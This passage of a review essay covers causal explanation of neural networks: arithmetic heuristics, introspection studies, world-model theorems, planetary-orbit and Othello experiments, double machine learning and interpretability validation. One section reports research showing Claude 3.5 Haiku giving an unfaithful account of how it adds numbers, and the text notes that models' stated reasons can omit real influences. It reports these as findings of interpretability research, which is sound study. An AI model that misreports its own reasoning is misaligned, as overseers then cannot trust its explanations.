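They also used distributed alignment search to intervene inside the models. They copied the number difference from one question and the unit difference from another into a third, and checked whether the model's answer matched the sum of the two differences. Interchange intervention accuracy was higher for this causal model than for the alternatives in every layer they reported. The alternatives, including one with both quantities on a common scale, still did better than chance.

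This experiment doesn't test whether the cues are coarse. Adding the exact number difference to the exact unit difference gives the correct margin, because

(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂) = (log r₁ + log s₁) − (log r₂ + log s₂).

The causal model in the experiment would thus answer every question correctly. Its success suggests that the network compares numbers and units separately. The surrogates provide the evidence that these comparisons are coarse.

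Sasaki and colleagues state that their methods do not identify a unique algorithm or rule out exact computation. The same model could use both exact computation and heuristics. Their account concerns answers that a model gives immediately. A related model that wrote out its reasoning before answering often converted the units explicitly.

### A textbook explanation of 36 + 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum at about 92, while another works out the last digit from a stored result, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model can reach the answer without carrying.

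When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. These steps do give 95, but they don't match the paths that the researchers found. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding. If so, the model's causal account of itself describes the textbook method that people use, which makes it plausible but also unfaithful.

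Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, so the model might also carry the one somewhere the researchers didn't see. They need a few hours to understand the paths for a prompt of tens of words.

### Whether models can report their own computation

Experiments that change one concept in a question show that models' stated reasons can omit important influences, but they don't show whether models could report those influences. Researchers have since tested whether models can report on their internals by changing something inside a network and asking the model about it, so they know what an accurate report would contain. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models can accurately report concepts inserted into their activations, but do so inconsistently. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*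 (2026) identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports a change and where it says the change occurred.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested eight models from seven families and found that none could detectably report the changes. The tests included sham runs in which nothing had changed, so a model that always reported a change would score no better than chance. The studies used different tasks, which may explain why their results differ. Even a model that can detect a planted concept may be unable to describe how it does addition.

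*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses another experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned two models to weigh the attributes of options in randomly chosen ways when making choices. The models' reports of these weights correlated with the weights behind their actual choices (r = 0.54 and 0.50), although nobody could have guessed the weights from common sense. But fine-tuning might have stored facts about each model's preferences, which the model then retrieved without examining how it made its choices.

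*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) looked inside the network for a sign of the difference. In models that reported accurately, the components that mattered for making a choice were more similar to those that mattered for reporting it. This suggests that choosing and reporting share some computation, but a stored fact that influences both could produce the same similarity.

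Training can also improve reports directly. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what internal features respond to and to predict the results of interventions. A trained version of Llama 3.1 scored 76 out of 100 for descriptions of the original model's features, compared with 40 without training and 70 for Qwen3, a different model of the same size. Two close relatives of Llama 3.1 scored 77, so the advantage may come from similar internals rather than from any special access a model has to itself. The descriptions used as correct answers in training came from other interpretability tools, so a model trained on them can learn those tools' mistakes.

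### Heuristics as a causal model

A defender of causal explanation can reply that a set of weighted heuristics is itself a causal model. Sasaki and colleagues write theirs as

A = Σ wⱼcⱼ,

where A is the model's preference, each cⱼ is a cue and wⱼ is its weight. The question determines the cues, and the cues determine the preference. If we set one cue from outside, A changes by that cue's weight times the change. Nikankin and colleagues intervened in much the same way when they switched off the neurons for a heuristic.

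I think this reply is right.

The mistake in these cases was choosing a causal model with a carrying step or a unit conversion because a person would work that way. But a model that sums cues is also risky, because with enough cues it can fit almost any behaviour. In the quantity comparisons, the surrogate with all the heuristic cues did best over all questions, but it did worse near the boundary than the surrogates with only coarse number and unit cues.

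A faithful account in terms of heuristics can be short. One sentence, "It checks which number and which unit is larger", explains most of Qwen's preferences in close comparisons. A faithful account of arithmetic may have to be longer. Nikankin and colleagues needed 3,200 neurons for each operation, and about 45% of the neurons important for one operation were not important for the others. A computer can still use such a long account to predict answers or choose which neurons to switch off.

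Without a single algorithm as the explanation, people lose a reason to expect the next answer to be right. The school method explains why every sum comes out correctly, including sums nobody has tried. A list of 3,200 contributions explains each answer separately, and using it to predict the answer to a new sum would mean adding up the contributions, which is no easier than running the network.

Researchers can recover some of that understanding by grouping neurons, such as by digit position, and accepting an approximate abstraction. The approximation is much more useful if they also say where it fails. The explanation "the model converts both lengths and compares them" predicts Qwen's answers well when one length is many times the other. But someone relying on it wouldn't know that the model is often wrong about pairs like 110 cm and 1.2 m.

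## Whether correlational training can produce a causal model of the world

Experiments on a network show only how it computes, whether it uses one algorithm or many heuristics. They don't show whether what it learned mirrors causes in the world.

Researchers often frame this question as whether a network has learned a "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term as still surprisingly ambiguous, with uses ranging from video generators to learned simulators. A model can predict how things usually go without being able to predict what would happen if somebody changed them, and only the second ability makes it causal.

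### Two causal models behind the same data

The main reason for doubt is the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues. Suppose X and Y are each 1 half the time and agree in 90% of cases. At least two causal models produce these data:

| | X causes Y | Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Where the values come from | X is a fair coin, and Y copies it 90% of the time | Y is a fair coin, and X copies it 90% of the time |
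| Probability that both are 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Probability that both are 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Suppose two sources produce binary variables X and Y with the same joint distribution, but X causes Y in the first and Y causes X in the second. In both, Y is 1 half the time overall and 90% of the time when X = 1, so a predictor trained on either source learns to output 0.9 when it sees X = 1. If someone sets X to 1 from outside, that prediction stays correct for the first source. It is wrong for the second, because setting X cuts its link to Y and Y remains a fair coin. More data or a larger network won't help the predictor tell the sources apart, because they agree on every frequency that anyone could observe without intervening.

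The example is typical, because for any causal model there is another that produces the same observational data but different effects of interventions. The theorem also covers the step from interventions to counterfactuals. Exceptions to this second part exist, but the probability of picking one at random is zero.

Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Causal-Neural Connection* that the theorem also holds for neural networks. They define causal models in which a separate network computes each variable from its causes and random noise. These models can match any structural causal model at all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. But a model that fits the observational data perfectly may still give the wrong effects, because many models that fit equally well give different ones. They therefore assume a causal graph and build it into the networks. In the example, a graph with an arrow from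 X to Y and no hidden common cause would fix the effect at 0.9.

The theorem limits what the data can establish. A network could still end up with the right causal model by luck, or because its design favours it. Richer data can also rule out some of the candidates. For instance, if X always comes before Y, Y can't cause X. But both variables could still be copies of an earlier hidden coin, each correct about 94.7% of the time, which would produce the same data and an effect of 0.5.

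### Adapting to any change

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

A simplified version of their argument uses the same X and Y. An agent bets on the value of Y and wins 1 if it is right. Before each bet, we tell it that somebody will set X to 1 with probability q, and will otherwise set Y to 0. The probability that Y = 1 is then

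q × P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)).

The agent should start betting on 1 when the probability of 1 exceeds one half. If X causes Y, that happens at q = 0.56. If Y causes X, the probability never exceeds one half, so the agent has no reason to switch. We can calculate the causal effect as 0.5/q, using the value of q at which an ideal agent switches. If the agent's expected winnings can be up to 0.02 below the best possible, it might switch slightly early or late, and our estimate would lie between 0.88 and 0.92.

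Regret is the shortfall from the best possible result. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has zero regret, its decisions are enough to work out the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the payoff, including variables the agent never observes. If regret is small but not zero, the error in these probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and the graph may be missing weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any such change.

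The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent performs well after every "local" intervention, which changes a variable without reference to the others, and after every random mixture of these.
- It knows which change has occurred but can't retrain afterwards.
- Its decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the payoff, as when a program classifies an image.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
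- The environment isn't one of a few finely tuned exceptions, such as one where a variable changes how much the payoff varies but never its average.

Allowing the agent to know about the change makes the result stronger, because an agent that can cope without knowing about the change could also cope if it knew. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

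None of this applies to a predictor that researchers test only on data like its training data. In both versions of the example, outputting 0.9 for X = 1 gives the lowest possible error on such a test, so achieving that error is no evidence of which causal model the predictor has learned, or whether it has learned one. The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data isn't enough to determine whether X causes Y, no learning method can guarantee good decisions after every change. Unlabelled data from changed environments can help. For example, if Y causes X, an intervention on Y will usually change how often X is 1, and a learner could detect this without seeing new values of Y.

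### Agents that can pursue many goals

Many agents change their environment as they act, and the 2024 theorem doesn't cover them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that can pursue many goals in a single environment. The environment has finitely many states, every state is reachable from every other, and taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent sees the full state and never chooses at random. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps to complete, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

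From such an agent's choices, one can calculate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of up to 51 steps and at most about 0.01 for goals of up to 5,001 steps.

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button opens a door. The agent must press the button 100 times, and its first action commits it either to the door opening at most 30 times or to the door opening more than 30 times. A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so we vary the threshold until its choice flips. If it flips at around 40, the door opens about 40% of the time.

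Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the recovered probabilities was still low. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Agents that care only about the immediate result of an action don't need to learn these probabilities, and Richens and colleagues construct one that chooses optimally whatever the probabilities are. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that see only part of the state or choose partly at random, and requires them to succeed at fewer goals.

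The resulting model covers the effects of the agent's own actions, which is causal knowledge but less than the 2024 theorem requires. If X and Y are two parts of the same state and change together, you usually can't tell from the probabilities of moving between states which causes the other. An agent could therefore be excellent at every goal in its usual environment and still fail when somebody intervenes on X. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

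Neither theorem shows how an agent stores its causal model. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that someone could work out the model by querying the policy enough. A huge table with the right decision for every situation would qualify. We therefore can't conclude that the network has an internal variable for each cause, or that distributed alignment search would find one. Richens and colleagues also say their theorem doesn't establish that the agent uses the model to plan. Querying the policy recovers how the environment behaves, which may differ from what the agent expected when it acted.

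### Orbits without gravity

Planetary motion is a good test case because physicists know the right causal model. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Newton's laws also predict what would happen if something changed a planet's speed or the sun's mass.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further on a small amount of data about a different quantity and examined its predictions for the rest. They reasoned that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should easily learn Newtonian quantities such as force.

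After further training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the remaining forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search gave a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. A comparison model that was directly given the masses, relative positions and relative velocities recovered the correct law each time.

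Vafa and colleagues' result is strong evidence that near-perfect prediction doesn't require Newton's laws, but weaker evidence about what prediction training can achieve in general, because the network's failure may partly come from how it received its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated symbols. The network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and did so only roughly. Without an accurate map of space, it couldn't calculate distances, and so couldn't calculate gravity.

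Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They used a simpler dataset of single planets and varied how many past positions the network received. Then they tested how well a linear formula could recover various quantities from the network's activations.

| Past positions visible | R² for gravitational force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
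|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The reason is easy to see from the equation of motion. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)².

With only two positions, the network has every term on the right-hand side except the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

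The networks that saw more positions predicted better, because fitting a long curve is less sensitive to noise. Choosing networks by prediction error alone would therefore have favoured Kepler's ellipses, and Liu and colleagues obtained the Newtonian quantities by restricting what the network could see. If a rocket changed the planet's speed, the old positions would mislead a network that fits an ellipse to all of them, while a network that uses only the last two would soon have all the information it needs. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian networks to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but call this speculation. Their linear formulas show that the force can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. The sun's pull was equally strong in all their data, so the network could not have learned from training what effect a heavier sun would have.

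Researchers can also supply more of the physics themselves. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) reports that learned mechanical equations improve the motion a model generates from images of four systems, including pendulums and springs. Building relative geometry into a next-token predictor also improved its forecasts. These gains come from assumptions added to the training, much like the causal graph Xia and colleagues add.

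### Board states that researchers can edit

Richens and Everitt cite more favourable evidence from a study of a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Its training data contained no pictures of the board, but researchers could read the state of the board from its activations. When they edited the activations to represent a different state, its predictions changed to match, even for states outside the range of its training data. Richens and Everitt say this is much like having a causal model.

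Vafa and colleagues tested other networks trained on Othello and found that they didn't make much use of the board in new tasks. The researchers assigned 0 or 1 to each board at random, trained a network on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same answer for different games that led to the same board. A transformer that had learned to predict moves did this no more consistently than one with no earlier training (0.70 against 0.71). It was also worse at giving different answers for different boards (0.62 against 0.84). When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but produced a board with the same legal moves as the true one.

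The two sets of results are compatible because editing the activations tests what the network uses to predict the next move, while training it on a new task tests what it can easily reuse. A network that represents the board just well enough to find the legal moves could pass the first test but fail the second.

Othello is also an easy case for learning causes from prediction. The moves determine the board, the board determines which moves are legal, and there is no hidden common cause. A network that tracks the board will therefore predict well. In hospital records, a network can predict just as well by tracking something that only correlates with the cause.

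### Causal parrots and records of experiments

Language models raise a different problem because their training text includes statements about causes. In 2023, Zečević and colleagues called these models "causal parrots". On their account, a model that correctly answers "Does smoking cause cancer?" may only have learned that certain words tend to follow others. The model picks up correlations among statements of causal facts, so it can repeat true claims about interventions without being able to work out the effect of an intervention that nobody has described.

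Fokoué (2026) argues in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* that virtually all current language models learn only from observational data and are therefore provably limited to the level of association. On this view, any apparent causal reasoning must come from regularities in the training data.

The usual reply is that text also records experiments. Suppose a collection of laboratory reports includes many sentences of the form "we set X to 1, and Y was 1" or "we set X to 1, and Y was 0". A model that predicts these reports well has to learn how often Y is 1 after "we set X to 1". If the reports are accurate and complete, that frequency is P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)). The model would learn 0.9 if X causes Y and 0.5 if Y causes X, just by predicting the next word.

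I find this reply convincing against the claim of impossibility. The causal hierarchy theorem applies to data about X and Y collected without intervention. The reports also state how X got its value, so correlations in the text carry information about interventions. Manuals, bug reports and clinical trials contain similar information. A model that learns by running programs and seeing the results gets this information directly.

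The reply doesn't show that language models have a general causal model. Published reports leave out failed experiments, and many causal statements in text are false. A model might also memorise the result of each experiment separately. To distinguish this from causal reasoning, researchers would have to test the model on new systems, where the right answer requires combining known causes in a way that no text describes. Richens and Everitt note that language models do well on causal reasoning benchmarks but that researchers still dispute how.

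### Equations extracted from a predictor

If a predictor has learned something about the world, scientists may want to extract it as a small set of causal equations. When the variables are named after physical quantities, such as temperature or sea ice, the equations look like a scientific theory. Buijsman treats them only as a candidate theory, because they reproduce the predictor's mistakes about the world, as with the asthma rule.

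A network can predict something accurately without explaining why it happens. Buijsman discusses a network that predicts how matter is distributed across the universe. It learned from physical simulations, and its output differs from theirs by less than 1%, but it doesn't contain their physical laws. Someone who had only the network could get accurate values from it but no explanation of why matter is distributed that way.

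An obvious remedy is to add the missing confounder to the inputs. Buijsman accepts that this can reduce the bias but argues that it isn't enough, because a predictor doesn't represent how its inputs affect one another. Suppose doctors give a higher dose T of a drug to patients with a higher severity of illness X, and Y is the length of the hospital stay in days:

T = X + V and Y = −T + 5X + E,

where V and E are independent noise. Each extra unit of the drug shortens the stay by one day. A perfect predictor of Y from T and X would learn the second equation, in which one more unit of severity adds five days. But sicker patients also get a higher dose, which takes one day off, so the total effect of severity is four days. To find this, we need the first equation, and predicting Y gives the network no reason to learn it.

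### Double machine learning

A flexible predictor can also get the effect of the dose wrong. Machine learning methods often shrink the influence of their inputs to avoid fitting noise. If the predictor captures only 90% of the influence of severity, the rest gets mixed up with the dose, because the two are correlated. Double machine learning, which Buijsman presents as an alternative, reduces this bias by also modelling how the confounders affect the treatment. In a common version, the steps are:

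1. Train one model to predict the treatment T from the confounders X, and subtract its predictions from T.
2. Train another model to predict the outcome Y from X, and subtract its predictions from Y.
3. Fit a line that predicts what is left of Y from what is left of T. Its slope is the estimated effect.

The first two steps use different data from the third, so that overfitting in the models doesn't distort the slope. What is left of T is the part of the dose that severity doesn't explain, so comparing patients by this part is closer to comparing equally sick patients who happened to get different doses. If X and V both have a variance of 1, the example gives these estimates:

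| Method | Estimated effect of one unit of the drug, in days |
|---|---|
| Ignore severity | +1.5 |
| Include severity but capture 90% of its influence | −0.75 |
| Double machine learning, with both models capturing 90% | −0.95 |
| True effect | −1 |

Double machine learning does better because the bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so a mistake about severity biases the result only if it appears in both models. An ordinary linear regression with the right variables and no shrinkage would also find the true effect here. But double machine learning also works with many confounders and complicated curves, where researchers can't write down the right regression in advance.

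Double machine learning still requires a causal graph to identify the confounders. If we treated a consequence of a drug, such as lower blood pressure, as a confounder, we would remove part of the effect we wanted to measure. No method can adjust for a confounder that nobody recorded. Buijsman describes a study of oil spills in which researchers drew a graph of how chemical dispersants affect bacteria and the breakdown of oil, then used double machine learning to estimate the strength of each link. They found that dispersants slowed the breakdown in water with little salt and sped it up in saltier water.

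Some researchers train networks to find the causal graph as well, but observational data often leave its arrows uncertain. One method that Buijsman reviews trains networks to generate data according to different candidate graphs and keeps the graph whose data look most realistic. In 100 runs on the same dataset, the method found one true arrow 54 times and reversed it 35 times. It included one false arrow in 95 of the runs.

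## What evidence shows that a causal account is faithful

Researchers can intervene on a trained network as often as they like, but they have no agreed standard for judging whether the results support a causal account of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the standards for research on networks' internal mechanisms as still evolving.

### From a probe to a counterfactual

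In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state exactly which quantity a claim is about, which interventions they need to measure it, and which rival explanations would have produced the same results. These requirements would apply, for example, to the claim "this direction represents sentiment", where a direction is a weighted combination of a layer's activations.

The usual starting point is a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations. Suppose a probe on layer 12 classifies new texts as positive or negative with 92% accuracy. This supports the claim that an outsider can read sentiment from layer 12, but the network might never use that information, since nobody has intervened to test whether it does. Joshi and colleagues cite a case in which probes could read parts of speech from BERT with over 97% accuracy, but removing the information that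 such probes rely on hardly affected how well BERT predicted words.

The next step is to push the activations along the direction and let the network finish its computation. If the replies become more positive the harder we push, we can use the direction to control sentiment on the prompts we tested. Joshi and colleagues raise cautions about this step for directions that make a model refuse requests, and these also apply here. The direction may mix several concepts, other directions may work equally well, and the push may affect the replies through a route the network doesn't normally use. For example, if the positive texts were mostly about food, the direction could represent both sentiment and topic. To separate them, we would need texts in which one changes without the other.

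A counterfactual claim is about a single case, such as a review that the model called positive but would have called negative if its position along the direction had been different. Pearl's method for evaluating such a claim is to infer the background conditions from what happened, change the variable, and recompute the outcome under the same conditions. Joshi and colleagues argue that overwriting activations performs only the second step, so most counterfactual claims about networks are really claims about interventions.

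This is too strict for claims about the network's own activations. The background conditions are the input and any random numbers the program draws, and a researcher who has recorded both can rerun the case exactly. The objection is stronger for claims about sentiment itself, because we have to decide what else should stay the same when the sentiment changes, and we can't determine that from the activations.

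| Evidence | What it supports | A rival it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads sentiment from layer 12 | The information is present in the layer | The network doesn't use it |
| Pushing along the direction makes replies more positive | The direction gives control on the tested prompts | The direction also carries topic |
| Rerunning one review with a changed activation reverses the answer | That activation made a difference to this answer | Other reviews depend on something else |

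### How papers word their claims

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, placed each claim's method and wording on Pearl's three levels. "Predicts" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. The wording was stronger than the evidence for 53.5% of the claims (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). Most of these claims were one level too strong, typically because a paper reported the result of an intervention as "the circuit" for a behaviour. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so the limited space in abstracts doesn't explain the overstatement.

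The figure depends on the rules and the rater. It fell to 47% when Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims whose only fault was a conventional verb or the word "the". The rules also treated "may encode" the same as "encodes". When the same model repeated the ratings in an automated procedure, the figure was 41.9%. Seven language models all assigned the wording the same level for only 34% of the claims. Joshi and colleagues warn against taking the result as evidence that the findings are unreliable, and mention a strongly worded paper whose findings several groups have replicated.

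### Explanations as answers to a set of questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many locations in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

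To avoid similar mistakes with networks, the paper proposes treating every explanation as a surrogate that answers a stated set of causal questions. The researcher has to declare three things: the questions and how often each one comes up, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then

Error(e) = E[D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)],

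where the average is over the questions q. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a special case. If every question is an interchange intervention and every answer is simply right or wrong, IIA equals 1 − Error(e). Nobody can ask every question about every input, so researchers have to estimate the error from a sample and should report how uncertain the estimate is. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, they should report all of them.

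A small example from the paper shows why the choice of questions matters. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Each candidate explanation keeps some of the nodes and fixes the others at 0.

| | Output on ordinary inputs | Output when X = 0 and we set A to 1 | Output when X = 0 and we set B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | X | 1 | 1 |
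| Explanation with A only | X | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation with B only | X | 0 | 1 |
| Explanation with A and B | X | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, all three explanations are perfect. Preferring the smallest explanation eliminates the correct one and leaves a tie between the other two. Intervening on each node separately leaves only the correct explanation, which includes both nodes. In general, adding questions can make a perfect explanation imperfect, but never the reverse. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing explanations. They could also choose questions that favour their preferred explanation. The framework can't prevent this, but it requires them to disclose which questions they chose.

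### Random networks as controls

A direct way to catch a dead salmon is to run the same method on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. If B random networks serve as controls, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports such a test of the sentiment probe, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews and 100 random versions of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks, although the later layers came closer. A random network still responds differently to "wonderful" and "terrible", so a probe can learn to tell such words apart. It would therefore be true that sentiment is readable from a layer, but this would reveal little about what BERT learned in training.

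Other probes passed the test in some layers. For parts of speech, the middle layers of the trained BERT did significantly better than those of the random networks. Another experiment tested whether a small Pythia model represents where places are. The researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised all later layers. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and the output of the last random layer still explained about 38%. By the last layer, the fully trained model did better than this, so training the later layers had added some geographical structure, but much less than a comparison with guessing would have suggested.

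Other methods also fail such controls. The paper cites studies in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in random networks, and others in which importance maps for images still looked plausible after researchers had randomised the weights. Passing the control shows only that an untrained network would not have given the same result. A parasite feature, for example, can use directions that a network acquired in training, so a comparison with random weights may not expose it.

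### Broken explanations of known systems

Researchers can use random networks to check whether a method finds structure where there is none, but they need systems whose structure they already know to check whether a test accepts the right explanation and rejects a slightly wrong one. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (July 2026), Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues collected ten such systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, electronic circuits, a 1970s microprocessor, and a transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, they wrote down an accepted high-level explanation, built the alignment map by hand, and made broken versions of the explanation.

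They then compared more than thirty measures of how good an explanation is. Many of these measures compare only outputs, or check what information a system contains. Each of six controlled tests included a broken explanation that either matched the correct one on ordinary runs or failed only under particular interventions. No measure of outputs or information detected the failures consistently. IIA detected two of the six, and a new measure, the causal abstraction error (CAE), detected all six.

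CAE starts from the definition of causal abstraction. It intervenes on one or more variables at both levels, translates the low-level result, and averages the mismatch with the high-level result. Unlike IIA, it can compare intermediate variables as well as the output. It also disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 when exactly one of its input x and a wire w is 1, but w is 0 in every ordinary run. An explanation that leaves out w and treats the output as a copy of x correctly predicts every ordinary run and every intervention on x. It fails only if someone sets w to 1. When CAE didn't disturb the omitted parts, it missed two of the six failures.

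About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the broken explanations, but rare errors take more. Méloux and colleagues tested an explanation of the compiled transformer that was wrong only when the first item in a list was the smallest. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the list's length, because longer lists triggered the error less often. By the same reasoning, if an explanation is wrong for one input in a thousand, it would take about 3,000 random trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the error.

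The same team designed the systems, the failures and the winning measure, so it would be useful to test CAE on failures designed by others. CAE also takes the alignment map as given. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass, which is the problem that the any-algorithm theorem raised. Their maps assign each low-level variable to at most one high-level variable. But variables in a trained network often share neurons, so researchers would first have to find suitable directions.

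### Confidence bounds for interventions

Even a good measure gives only an estimate when researchers can't try every intervention. If they fix the number of trials at 1,000 in advance, a standard bound puts the true accuracy within about 4 percentage points of the estimate, with 95% confidence. But researchers often watch the results come in and stop when they look good, which makes the bound invalid. In another study from July 2026, Asiaee uses confidence sequences, ranges that stay valid however often researchers check them. A version that uses low variation in the scores to narrow the ranges needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials than a simpler one.

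Asiaee first applied the method to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The explanations were smaller versions of the network, which kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer or merged the units into that many. An intervention swapped each of these units with its value on another image with probability p. The results depended heavily on p:

| Method for reducing the layer to 256 units | Agreement with the network at p = 0.1 | Agreement at p = 0.5 |
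|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keep random units | 0.954 | 0.521 |

With mild swaps, 64 trials were enough to show that the best explanation agrees with the network at least 90% of the time. With severe swaps, none of the explanations came close to 90%. A reported 0.99 is therefore hard to interpret without the swap probability. Either probability could be the right choice, because mild swaps keep the network closer to its ordinary states, while severe swaps test more combinations of units.

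The second experiment measured how well sets of attention heads in GPT-2 small restore its ability to work out who receives an object. The score is 0 if restoring the heads' activations recovers none of the model's normal behaviour and 1 if it recovers all of it. A set of 3 heads scored 0.964 and a set of 13 scored 0.972. After 110 trials, Asiaee could conclude that the smaller set's true score was at least 0.90. Both sets do well, so we can't use the score to decide which is the better account of the mechanism. More trials would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't settle this, and Asiaee says that the method addresses estimation rather than identifiability.

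### Predicting the network and predicting the world

A faithful account should also predict what the network does with new kinds of input. Joshi and colleagues list several results that did not carry over, including edits to a model's stored facts that stopped working when the question was reworded, and probes that failed on data unlike their training data. The test is most informative when researchers settle the alignment map beforehand and predict the network's mistakes as well as its right answers. A failed prediction can mean that the account was wrong from the start or that the network handles the new inputs differently.

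To be faithful, a causal account has to predict the network's outputs, even when those outputs are wrong. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict people's medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate matched the network closely (R² = 0.92) but predicted the real costs much less well, with an R² of 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for an ordinary linear model trained directly on the costs. The surrogate missed only a small part of the network's behaviour, but that part included what made the network better than a linear model. The surrogate may also have copied some of the network's errors, since it was fitted to the network's predictions and not to the real costs.

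In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house prices, using only homes in the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate was about equally faithful to the network in that range and in the top tenth (R² of about 0.65). It predicted real prices less accurately than the network in the middle range but more accurately in the top tenth, because there it departs from the network where the network is wrong. Someone who used the surrogate to find the network's mistakes could therefore overlook them.

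### Which actions count as interventions

All of these tests assume that we know when someone has carried out the intervention a causal model describes. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) uses an imaginary conversation to show that this assumption can make a model impossible to refute. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B. Sofia tells him that A causes B, so if he sets B to 5, A will vary as before. He does something that makes B equal to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries another way of making B equal to 5, A varies as before, and Sofia says this confirms her model.

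Sofia accepts an action as the right intervention only if the result matches her prediction. By that standard, someone who believed that B causes A could never be wrong either. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that four reasonable-sounding rules together lead to this circle:

- If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- An action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
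- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- An action that creates dependencies the graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

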